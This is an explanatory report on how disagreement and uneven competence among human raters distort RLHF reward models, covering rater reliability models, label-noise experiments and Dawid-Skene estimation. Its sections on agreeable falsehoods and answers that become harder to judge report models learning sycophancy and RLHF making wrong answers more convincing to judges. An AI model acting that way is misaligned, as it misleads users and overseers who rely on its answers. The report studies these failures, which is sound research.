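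Experts may not be able to state their own standards fully, either. Lin and colleagues tried to make a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduce each expert's scores. They first gave it the expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert said they used. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on tacit knowledge, or that they had rationalized their scores, since they described their criteria only after scoring. A larger model might have made better use of the criteria.

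The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If the prompt is ambiguous, a developer can rewrite it or reward answers that ask for clarification. If raters dispute the standards, the developer can choose a policy. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of random carelessness because the errors partly cancel out. If the cause is taste, more votes give a better estimate of how the public is divided but don't resolve the disagreement.

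### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Experts don't always disagree with one another on matters of taste. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers, mostly from leading US creative writing programs, imitate passages by 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded, did the same from a prompt with 20 sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers with no special training in writing then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

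On writing quality, the trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The percentages come from odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which look more extreme because each is the square of the ordinary odds. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did (kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08). Training had given them something like a shared standard, even though writing quality has no objectively correct answer.

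*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons that the writers and 131 lay judges gave. Lay judges tended to reward passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. The writers discussed the narrator's perspective, imagery and syntax, and more often pointed to particular lines. One lay judge complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. That is a legitimate complaint about quality, but it would be a mistake if the judge had been asked which passage sounded more like Wallace.

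The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups now preferred the AI passages. The trained writers chose them 58% of the time for quality and 74% for similarity to the author's style, while the general readers chose them 70% and 80% of the time. The gap between the groups on quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12. Part of the trained writers' earlier dislike was apparently a reaction to clichés and other habits of AI prose that fine-tuning removed.

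A weight based on how much experts and generalists differ can therefore become outdated when the model changes, even if the raters stay the same. In interviews after learning which passages were AI-generated, several of the writers also doubted their ability to recognize good writing, and one worried about having looked mainly for readability.

### Whose judgment should count

One position is that the expert's label is the target and a generalist's label is a cheaper approximation of it. The trained writers' labels support this position, since the writers agreed with one another and gave specific reasons. The case is also strong in health, where a reply that pleases users may not help them. Psychiatrist A pointed out that a reassuring reply can feel supportive now and delay treatment for years. On this view, a generalist's label should count for more in subjects where that person usually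 agrees with the experts, and for little elsewhere.

The other position is that users are the proper judges of a product's style and usefulness, and that an expert is one voice among several. Chakrabarty and colleagues observe that their general readers represent book buyers better than trained writers do. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, caregivers and peer support workers may have different but well-founded ideas of a good reply, and that consulting only clinicians gives clinicians the power to define one. On this view, weights should make the raters resemble the users, as in an opinion poll, and unusual taste shouldn't reduce a rater's weight. Hired raters are imperfect stand-ins for users, though, because people paid to compare two short passages may judge writing differently from people who chose to read a book.

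The writing experiment shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on the comparisons made before fine-tuning and gives trained writers a share w of the total weight. The average preference for AI passages is then

0.27w + 0.57(1 − w)

The labels split evenly when w, the trained writers' weight, is about 0.23. Above that they favor the human passages on average, and below it the AI passages. Counting every label equally also sets a weight. Three trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair, so the writers would have 14% of the weight, and the AI passages would win with about 53%. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, so the weights would affect only the size of the score gap. In the Bradley-Terry model, the trained writers' 58% preference for the AI passages corresponds to a gap of 0.32, and the general readers' 70% to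 a gap of 0.85.

Developers can't avoid the choice by giving more weight to raters who agree with others. This weighting would favor the trained writers, who share a standard, over the general readers, whose tastes vary but who buy most of the books. Among the psychiatrists, it could give C less weight for applying a clear rule that the others didn't share.

Another option is to keep the disagreement in the data. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, then storing that approach with each rating. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to ratings from psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. They concede that this is harder for a general chatbot, because there is no way to know whether the next user is curious or in danger. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead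 of a single number. These models were better than standard ones at telling disputed pairs of answers from agreed ones. Standard reward models often favored one answer in a disputed pair as strongly as they did in an agreed pair.

A developer can also have experts judge some criteria and users judge others, as Coyne recommends. For the man taking metoprolol, a cardiologist should decide whether the answer gives the right warning, and people like him can judge whether it is clear and considerate. But psychiatrist B's objection to cold replies applies here too. If the correct answer is so curt that the man ignores it, its tone affects his safety, and the cardiologist may not be the best person to predict how he will react.

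## What uneven competence does to a reward model

A rater with no medical training who picks the warm but wrong answer about metoprolol may have guessed, or may have been swayed by something that sways most people without medical training, such as a reassuring tone. The label is the same in both cases. Over thousands of labels, guesses weaken what a reward model learns about a subject, while a shared mistake can lead it to score wrong answers above correct ones.

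### How closely a rater follows the true scores

The Bradley-Terry formula gives every rater the same chance of picking the better answer. To let raters differ, researchers multiply the score gap by the rater's sharpness, β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

The scores here are the true ones, which nobody observes. A rater with a β of 0 is guessing, and one with a very large β almost always picks the better answer. Ordinary reward-model training in effect sets β to 1 for everyone. Liu and colleagues describe versions that give each rater a single β. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets β depend on both the rater and the comparison, so a programmer can have a β of 1 on code and 0.25 on medicine. The table gives the chance that a rater picks the better answer.

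| Sharpness (β) | True gap of 1 | True gap of 2 | True gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.2 | 45% | 40% | 31% |

A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse answer, and who does so more often as the gap grows.

A rater's reliability depends on how different the answers are as well as on the rater's sharpness, β. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculated reliability for two answers drawn at random from one language model, with true scores that follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the scores is 1, a rater with a β of 1 labels 67.5% of pairs correctly. If it is about 3.2, the same rater labels 84% correctly. Only the product of β and the standard deviation matters, so halving the spread of the scores lowers accuracy as much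 as halving the rater's sharpness.

The formula also assumes that anyone with a positive β will get a question right if the gap is large enough. That assumption fits a rater who knows a little medicine better than it fits one who isn't paying attention. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead models an inattentive rater as someone who either judges carefully or flips a coin on each comparison. A rater who judges carefully a third of the time would be right on 63% of pairs with a gap of 2, about the same as an attentive rater with a β of 0.25. At a gap of 8, the inattentive rater is still right only 67% of the time, while the attentive one is right 88% of the time.

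### Random error shrinks scores

Suppose that a share p of the labels on some kind of comparison favor the correct answer. If the reward model puts the correct answer g points above the wrong one, its average loss on these comparisons is

−p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g)

The slope of this expression is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(g) = p, which means that

g = log(p / (1 − p))

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the learned gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled labels, whoever gave them.

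If the true gap in a set of medical comparisons is 2, experts with a β of 1 are right 88% of the time and generalists with a β of 0.25 are right 62% of the time. If experts supply 20% of the labels and generalists supply the other 80%, the pooled labels are right 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.62, or about 67%, of the time. A reward model trained on them still scores the correct answer higher, but only by about 0.73, little more than a third of the true gap.

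Uneven competence among raters may not matter much when developers use a reward model for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues point out that only the order of the scores affects the choice, so any distortion that preserves the order is harmless. Answers to a medical question compete only with other answers to the same question. If the scores of all medical answers shrank by the same factor, best-of-N selection would still make the same choices.

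Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the size of the score gap between answers, because it weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution to this trade-off. Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 7.4, while a gap of 0.73 multiplies them by only 2.1. A model that began by giving the right answer half the time would end at 88% with the larger gap and 67% with the smaller one. Training still helps in the subject where raters are less competent, but it fixes fewer mistakes there.

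A reward model can rank answers in the wrong order when the learned value of some qualities shrinks and that of others doesn't. A generalist who can't tell whether it is safe to stop metoprolol can still see that an answer is polished. Suppose the reward model has learned from all subjects together that polish is worth 1.0, and must score a plain correct answer against a polished wrong one. In a subject where every rater has a β of 1, correctness is worth 2, so the correct answer wins by one point. In medicine, correctness is worth only 0.73, so the correct answer loses by 0.27. The reward model scores the wrong answer higher, although most of the medical labels favored the correct one when the answers were equally polished.

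This result depends on raters rewarding polish as much in medicine as in other subjects. If generalists judged style as poorly as they judge drug information, the style bonus would shrink too, and the correct answer would still score higher. That seems unlikely, since they can judge style without medical training. The result also depends on the medical data containing few direct comparisons between plain correct answers and polished wrong ones. With many such comparisons, a flexible model would learn which answer raters choose, though generalists might well choose the polished one.

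### Shared error reverses scores

Now suppose the wrong answers to some medical questions are reliably more soothing than the correct ones. Generalists pick the correct answer only 40% of the time, and experts pick it 85% of the time. The two groups supply the same shares of the labels as before. The pooled rate is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.40, or 49%, and the learned gap is −0.04, so the reward model scores the wrong answer slightly higher.

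With little data, the model could easily learn a positive gap by chance when the true gap is only −0.04. More data makes that less likely. The wrong answer has a 58% chance of winning the majority with about 100 such labels, a 74% chance with 1,000, and a 98% chance with 10,000. A developer who noticed that the reward model was unsure about these questions and bought more labels from the same mixture of people would make it more consistently wrong.

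Asking several generalists about each pair also makes things worse. If their errors on a given pair are independent, taking the majority vote of five raters raises accuracy from 62% to 72%, but lowers it from 40% to 32%. Getting a larger share of the labels from experts does help. Here the correct answer moves ahead once experts supply more than 22% of the labels, only slightly above the 20% in the example.

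The rough conversions from GPQA and from lay judgments of medical answers put generalists at 56% and 54%, just above the 50% expected from guessing. Reversal, which requires accuracy below 50%, is therefore more likely in narrower groups of questions, where an average for the subject can hide it.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of random mistakes by adding them on purpose. Wu used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons made by crowd workers, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, then trained two reward models on each version. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both very small by current standards.

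In the smaller model, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between chosen and rejected answers. In the larger model, it took 33%. The log-odds formula gives similar figures, predicting that swapping 20% of labels should halve a learned gap of 2 and swapping 25% should halve a very small one. The larger model's gap shrank less than the formula predicts, which Wu attributes to the model's greater capacity.

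Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, dropped by less than one percentage point with 10% of the labels swapped. The smaller model stayed above 61% with 30% swapped, and accuracy fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Shrinkage produces this pattern because accuracy depends on the order of two scores, not the distance between them. The smaller model's predictions also fit shrinkage. As the noise increased, the confident correct ones disappeared, but confident wrong ones did not become more common.

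A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal. Wu also found that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. This resembles the polish example, where an easily visible feature gains influence as the evidence about content weakens.

Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the damaged reward models to select among them, and scored the selected answers with the undamaged model. The benefit of selection shrank as the noise increased, and at 50% noise the selected answers were no better than random ones. Yet the scores each damaged model gave its own selections kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew. The undamaged model was itself trained on HH-RLHF labels, so its scores measure how much of the original signal survived, not how good the answers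 were.

The effect of labeling mistakes depends on which pairs are mislabeled as well as how many. In two further versions, Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the clear-cut pairs made the smaller model order 23% of test pairs differently from the undamaged one. Swapping the close pairs raised this to 40%, almost as bad as the 44% that resulted from swapping half of all labels at random. Every label in the targeted group was wrong, so this is closer to shared error than to random noise. It's also closer to what uneven competence would produce, if experts are mainly useful for close calls that generalists get wrong.

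Errors in real labels are not spread randomly, and estimates of how common they are vary. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites earlier work that put the noise above 20% in many datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF and reports more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise treats the chance of a flipped label as dependent on the content of the pair. When Wu asked 50 people to judge 20 HH-RLHF pairs each, they matched the recorded label only 56% of the time. Some of the disagreement reflects taste, so none of these figures is a rate of factual error.

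Asking raters for their reasons may not reveal which labels are unreliable. On a fifth of the trials in the same study, Wu secretly swapped in the answer participants had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 9% of the swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

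### Agreeable falsehoods

Wu's random swaps can't show whether people share mistakes. The best-known evidence that they do comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. One of the easiest was that sound can travel through a vacuum. One of the hardest was that a probability density can never exceed one, which few people without some training in statistics could confidently reject.

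For each misconception, a language model wrote a paragraph refuting it and a persuasive paragraph defending it, which was selected from 4,096 attempts. Five crowd workers then compared the two without looking anything up. They usually chose the refutation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. In terms of the sharpness model, β fell toward zero as the questions went beyond the workers' knowledge. Flattery can't explain their choices, because the workers weren't the people who held the false belief.

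The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the defense above the refutation 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues also used it to choose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to defend the misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one. So the reward model often chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

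Crowd workers' mistakes may be only part of the cause. Claude 2's reward model was also trained on AI judgments of harmlessness, and a reward model may fail to detect a falsehood however good its labels are. The difficulty levels came from a model's judgments, not a test of people, and Sharma and colleagues caution that some of the "misconceptions" might be true. They also didn't compare crowd workers with experts.

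Newer work suggests that raters do prefer agreement, but unevenly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. HH-RLHF has crowd workers judge answers as if they had written the prompts. Chatbot Arena records the votes of real users, and Community Alignment drew raters from five countries to capture diverse values. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

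| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a user's claim | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the effect is harmless, because people reasonably like agreement with something true. The worrying result is in the last row. When a claim about morals or relationships was invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters still strongly favored agreement, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against it. The prompts and instructions also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of raters. Still, a developer can't assume that raters share the same error in every dataset, or correct for it with one adjustment.

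The overall effect is also modest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. By the log-odds formula, that would give agreeable answers an advantage of about 0.35. This would not reverse a true gap of 2 in a subject with sharp raters, but it would cancel about half of the 0.73 gap that remained in the medical example.

Shapira and colleagues prove how raters' bias toward agreement gets into a reward model. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they consider every pair of answers in which one agrees with the belief and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' preferences, the average difference in learned reward between agreeing and correcting answers has the same sign as this number. Because the proof assumes unlimited data, collecting more labels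 from the same population would not remove the bias.

Even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, the average log-odds can be negative, because log-odds give extra weight to lopsided pairs. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is then slightly negative, so the reward model would favor correction on average.

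Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by adding a false suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. They didn't trace the faulty scores to particular raters, and some may reflect facts the reward models lacked. They suggest that gaps in raters' knowledge could be one cause, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will favor the answer that confirms it, but they did not test this.

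### Answers that become harder to judge

So far this report has treated a rater's sharpness in a subject as a fixed number. Training can lower it, because a language model rewarded for approval may learn to give the kinds of wrong answers that raters miss. In the study of student programmers and hurried readers described earlier, Wen and colleagues measured how often a model's answers were correct before and after RLHF, and how often people thought they were. They also measured how often people accepted wrong answers, using only tasks that both versions of the model had failed, so that a difference in ability could not affect the result.

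RLHF made the model's answers more convincing but not more correct, and the students' error rate rose from 31% to 46% even though the students themselves had not changed. If they had been choosing between answers with a true gap of 2, that rise would correspond to a fall in β from about 0.40 to 0.08, although judging one program at a time isn't quite the same task.

As in the writing experiment, an estimate of how well people judge can therefore go out of date when the model changes. Experiments by Wu and by Shapira and colleagues are consistent with this concern. They found that selecting answers more strongly by a flawed reward model's scores can raise those scores without improving the answers, or can make agreement with falsehoods more common. Neither study followed human raters through successive rounds of training, which would be necessary to measure how quickly their ability to judge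 answers declines.

### Can a reward model be better than its raters?

All this may well matter less than it seems, because a reward model learns what thousands of labels have in common and can average out individual mistakes. In the shrinkage example, the average rater was right 67% of the time, yet the reward model, with its gap of 0.73, ranks the correct answer first every time if nothing else differs between the two answers. A majority of 21 generalists with a β of 0.25 is also right about as often as one expert with a β of 1, and the generalists may be easier to find than, say, a cardiologist.

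HH-RLHF offers some support. According to Wu, the dataset's researchers agreed with its raters 63% of the time, while Sharma and colleagues cite a large reward model that predicted the raters' choices about 72% of the time. Under the earlier assumptions of equal reliability and independent errors, 63% agreement implies that researchers and raters are each right about 75% of the time. A reward model that was always right would therefore match the raters' labels only about 75% of the time, because the other labels are wrong. One that matches 72% would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the raters.

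But a reward model could also reach 72% by learning the raters' biases, if raters share a tendency to favor confident or agreeable answers. Sharma and colleagues reached 71% on the helpfulness part of the same dataset with a simple regression on 23 features of the answers, including whether they were truthful and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The features that helped predict the labels included both virtues and biases, so a model can raise its agreement with held-out labels by learning either.

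Whether a reward model ranks answers correctly on a given kind of question depends on whether the labels are right more than half the time. Sun and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their proof that a model that closely predicts the labels will also mostly recover the true order. The proof requires that raters are never worse than chance and get more reliable as the gap in quality between answers widens. Their simulations meet the same condition, with 40,000 labels and error rates from 5% to 38%. They judged reward models by how much the selected answers improved. The Bradley-Terry model did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and a simpler classifier lost less as errors increased. These results don't apply when β is negative. In the reversal example, the average rater is right 49% of the time, but the reward model averages out the noise and is wrong every time.

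Accurate labels in other subjects might make up for poor ones in medicine. A reward model starts out as a language model that may already have learned that stopping metoprolol suddenly is dangerous. If competent raters reward correct answers in code and mathematics, the model might learn to reward correctness in general, including in medicine, where the labels are too noisy to teach this. That is plausible when the medical labels are random, because they don't consistently favor anything else. It's much less plausible when they are consistently wrong, because a flexible model would fit both patterns, rewarding correctness in code and reassurance in medicine. Wu's swaps didn't depend on subject, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman's specialized raters were simulations that judged simple control tasks instead of text, so neither experiment shows how well a preference for correctness transfers between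 subjects.

A developer can't answer the question by testing the reward model on more labels from the same people. If generalists supply the test labels in the reversal example, a reward model that always prefers the soothing wrong answer will score 60% and one that always prefers the correct answer will score 40%, so the developer would keep the model that prefers the wrong answer.

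## Estimating rater reliability without knowing the right answers

A developer who wants to give a cardiologist's label more weight than a generalist's needs to know how often each is right, but usually has no correct labels to check against. Medicine had this problem long before RLHF, because doctors disagree about patients and often no test settles who is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from their ratings alone. Most later work extends the Dawid-Skene model.

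*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original data. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

Dawid and Skene's method estimates both the patients' true categories and how often each anaesthetist made each kind of mistake, without knowing either in advance. It starts with a guess about one, uses it to estimate the other, and goes back and forth. The estimated categories are used to count each anaesthetist's mistakes, and the resulting error rates are used to work out the most likely category for each patient.

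### The model and the loop

The model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each possible label for each true category. An anaesthetist might nearly always recognize a healthy patient but often rate the sickest patients one step too healthy, a pattern that a single accuracy figure would hide. A four-point scale requires 12 separate numbers per rater. In *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, Li and Yu (2014) warn that a model this flexible often overfits small datasets.

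Two numbers describe a rater's reliability when comparing answers A and B: how often the rater picks A when A is better, and how often the rater picks B when B is better. If software shuffles the order of the answers, these numbers differ only when the rater favors one position, so a single reliability p is usually enough.

In the general model, π_k is the share of items whose true label is k, and θ_j(k, l) is the probability that rater j answers l when the truth is k. The first step calculates how likely each label is to be the true one for item i, given the labels y_ij from its raters:

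T_i(k) = π_k · ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m [π_m · ∏_j θ_j(m, y_ij)]

The second step treats these probabilities as fractional counts and uses them to update the error rates:

θ_j(k, l) = (sum of T_i(k) over items that rater j labeled l) / (sum of T_i(k) over all items that rater j labeled)

The new π_k is the average of T_i(k) over all items. Statisticians call this loop expectation-maximization, or EM, and often start it from a majority vote. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure." Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the loop can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

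### What each vote is worth

Suppose a developer already knows each rater's reliability, and that either answer is equally likely to be the better one. The first step then amounts to a vote in which each rater's label counts

log(p / (1 − p))

If one rater with a reliability of 0.9 picks B and two raters with a reliability of 0.6 pick A, the weighted vote gives B 2.20 and A 0.81. The probability that B is correct is σ(2.20 − 0.81) = 0.80. With these three raters, the weighted vote always follows the best one and is right 90% of the time. A majority vote is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than asking the best rater alone.

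A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. One who is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so their vote for A is evidence for B. If a rater's reliability is σ(β × gap), where β is their sharpness, then their weight is the log-odds, β × gap. A label should therefore get more weight when the rater is sharper or the answers differ more.

### Two rounds by hand

In this example, three raters judge nine comparisons, nobody knows the correct labels, and each rater has a single reliability. The last two columns give the estimated probability that rater 1 is right.

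| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | A | A | 99% | 98% |
| 3 and 4 | B | B | B | 99% | 98% |
| 5 | A | B | A | 89% | 88% |
| 6 | B | A | B | 89% | 88% |
| 7 | A | A | B | 89% | 88% |
| 8 | B | B | A | 89% | 88% |
| 9 | A | B | B | 40% | 50% |

Rater 1 matches the majority on eight of the nine comparisons, and the others each match it on seven. The starting odds that a rater is right are therefore 8 to 1 for rater 1 and 3.5 to 1 for the others. On the first four comparisons, all three agree, so the odds that their answer is right are 8 × 3.5 × 3.5 = 98 to 1. On comparisons 5 to 8, raters 2 and 3 disagree and their odds cancel, which leaves odds of 8 to 1 that rater 1 is right. On comparison 9, raters 2 and 3 both disagree with rater 1, so the odds that rater 1 is right are 8 / (3.5 × 3.5) = 0.65, a probability of 40%.

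Rater 1's new reliability is the average of the round 1 column:

(4 × 0.990 + 4 × 0.889 + 0.395) / 9 = 0.879

Rater 2 is right with probability 0.990 on the first four comparisons, 0.111 on comparisons 5 and 6, 0.889 on 7 and 8, and 0.605 on 9. The average is 0.729, the same as rater 3's.

In round 2, the odds are 7.26 for rater 1 and 2.70 for each of the others, so comparison 9 is a toss-up. In round 3, the probability that rater 1 is right about it rises to 55%. The loop therefore overturns the majority vote because of rater 1's record on the other comparisons.

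If the loop keeps running, the estimates move very slowly toward 100% for rater 1 and 67% for the others. Nine comparisons are too few to show that rater 1 is perfect, and an estimate of 100% would give that rater's vote infinite weight. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, and that the 1979 paper contains examples. Their software avoids this by using a weak prior for each rater, equivalent to about eight earlier ratings, 60% of them correct. If the true labels were known and a rater got nine out of nine right, the estimate would be (9 + 4.8) / (9 + 8), or 81%.

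### Where the information comes from

It may seem odd that labels alone can reveal who is reliable. Two raters aren't enough: the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers fits a reliability of either 84% or 16%, even if all of them are equally good. With three raters, agreement rates say much more. If raters 1 and 2 agree on a share a₁₂ of comparisons and err independently, then

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

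Each pair of raters has such an equation, and combining the three gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

In the table, rater 1 agrees with each of the others on six of the nine comparisons, and the others agree with each other on five. The right-hand side is (1/3 × 1/3) / (1/9) = 1, so rater 1's reliability is 100%, the value the loop was approaching.

The formula works only if raters have judged some of the same comparisons, because it needs their agreement rates. It therefore can't estimate reliability from a dataset with one label per comparison. Raters must also err independently once the true answer is fixed, because otherwise the first equation is false. Finally, a square root can be positive or negative, so rater 1 could be always right or always wrong. To rule out the second, the developer has to assume that raters are better than chance on the whole.

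*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says that the model simplifies reality but calls it a workhorse that has proved very useful. The independence assumption is doubtful even for the original data, since an anaesthetist who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it the same way a few weeks later.

### Later versions and a test of 17 methods

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. Whitehill and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2009. In their model, the probability of a correct label is σ(d × q), where q is the rater's quality and d is how easy the item is (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*). This has the same form as the sharpness formula, with easiness in place of the score gap. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also models how well an item separates good raters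 from poor ones and how easily its label can be guessed.

Raykar and colleagues (2010) trained a classifier while estimating the raters' error rates. Such a model predicts each item's label from its content, instead of using the same π_k for every item, and counts the prediction as another vote. This is especially useful when labels are scarce. In *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) combined a classifier with the Dawid-Skene model and labeled about 126,000 images with 80% accuracy, using 0.35 simulated human labels per image. Without the classifier, the model needed 6.7 times as many. They based the simulated raters on real people's error patterns. They also found that training the classifier on images nobody had labeled could start a harmful feedback loop, which they had to correct. In preference training,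 a reward model can replace the classifier.

Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets of labels from paid online workers, and none was consistently best. The table shows accuracy on the four datasets where workers chose from a fixed set of options.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two products the same? | 3 | 89.7% | 93.7% | 93.8% |
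| Is this tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| How relevant is this document? | 4.9 | 54.2% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Which age rating suits this website? | 8.4 | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.5% |

The Dawid-Skene model and two close relatives did best overall on these four datasets. On the fifth, where workers scored the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, a plain average beat every more elaborate method. The confusion matrix was most useful for matching products. Workers were much better at recognizing that two products were different than at recognizing that they were the same, because one visible difference rules out a match, while confirming a match means checking every feature.

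More complicated models were often no better. Whitehill and colleagues' difficulty model took over an hour and a half on the document task, compared with 11 seconds for Dawid-Skene, and was less accurate. Models that gave each worker several skills weren't significantly better either. But each dataset contained one narrow kind of task, so this barely tested whether someone can judge code well and medicine badly.

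On the website task, every method scored between 35% and 37%, even though each site had more than eight labels. Zheng and colleagues suggest that workers are worse at questions with several options, and that the methods are sensitive to poor workers. The low scores could also come from workers making the same mistakes, or from reference labels that follow a different standard from the workers'.

Simulations can make the gains look larger. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, with three labels per item. Dawid-Skene scored 88.2% and majority voting scored 81.2%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two deliberately bad ones, the scores were 88.7% and 85.4%, less than half the original gap. Liao and colleagues found that simulated workers whose mistakes are spread evenly make labeling look easier than it is, because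 real people tend to confuse particular categories.

### When most raters share a misconception

Suppose a cardiologist and two generalists judge the same comparisons about heart drugs, and the cardiologist is always right. The generalists share an intuition that is right on 60% of the comparisons and favors a soothing but wrong answer on the other 40%. Each generalist follows this intuition 90% of the time and picks the other answer, at random, the remaining 10%. A generalist is therefore right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, of the time.

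The two generalists agree with each other on 82% of the comparisons, and each agrees with the cardiologist on 58%. The agreement formula gives

cardiologist: (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.04, so p = 0.60

generalist: (2p − 1)² = 0.64 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.64, so p = 0.90

The method treats the generalists' shared intuition as the truth. When both generalists pick the soothing answer and the cardiologist disagrees, the generalists' combined weight is 4.39 and the cardiologist's is 0.41. The method therefore estimates a 2% probability that the cardiologist is right, although the cardiologist is right every time.

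Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the labels would look exactly the same if the generalists' intuition were always correct and the cardiologist were wrong at random on 40% of the comparisons. No statistical test of the labels can distinguish the two situations. Any reliability estimate based on labels alone, including Huang and colleagues' estimates for MultiPref's raters, measures how closely a rater follows a consensus.

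Weighting votes by these estimates can do more harm than counting them equally. If only the cardiologist and one generalist judge a pair and they disagree, equal votes produce a tie, which alerts the developer to a problem. The weighted vote follows the generalist, who is wrong in every such case. A developer who used the estimates to drop the rater with the lowest estimated reliability would drop the cardiologist.

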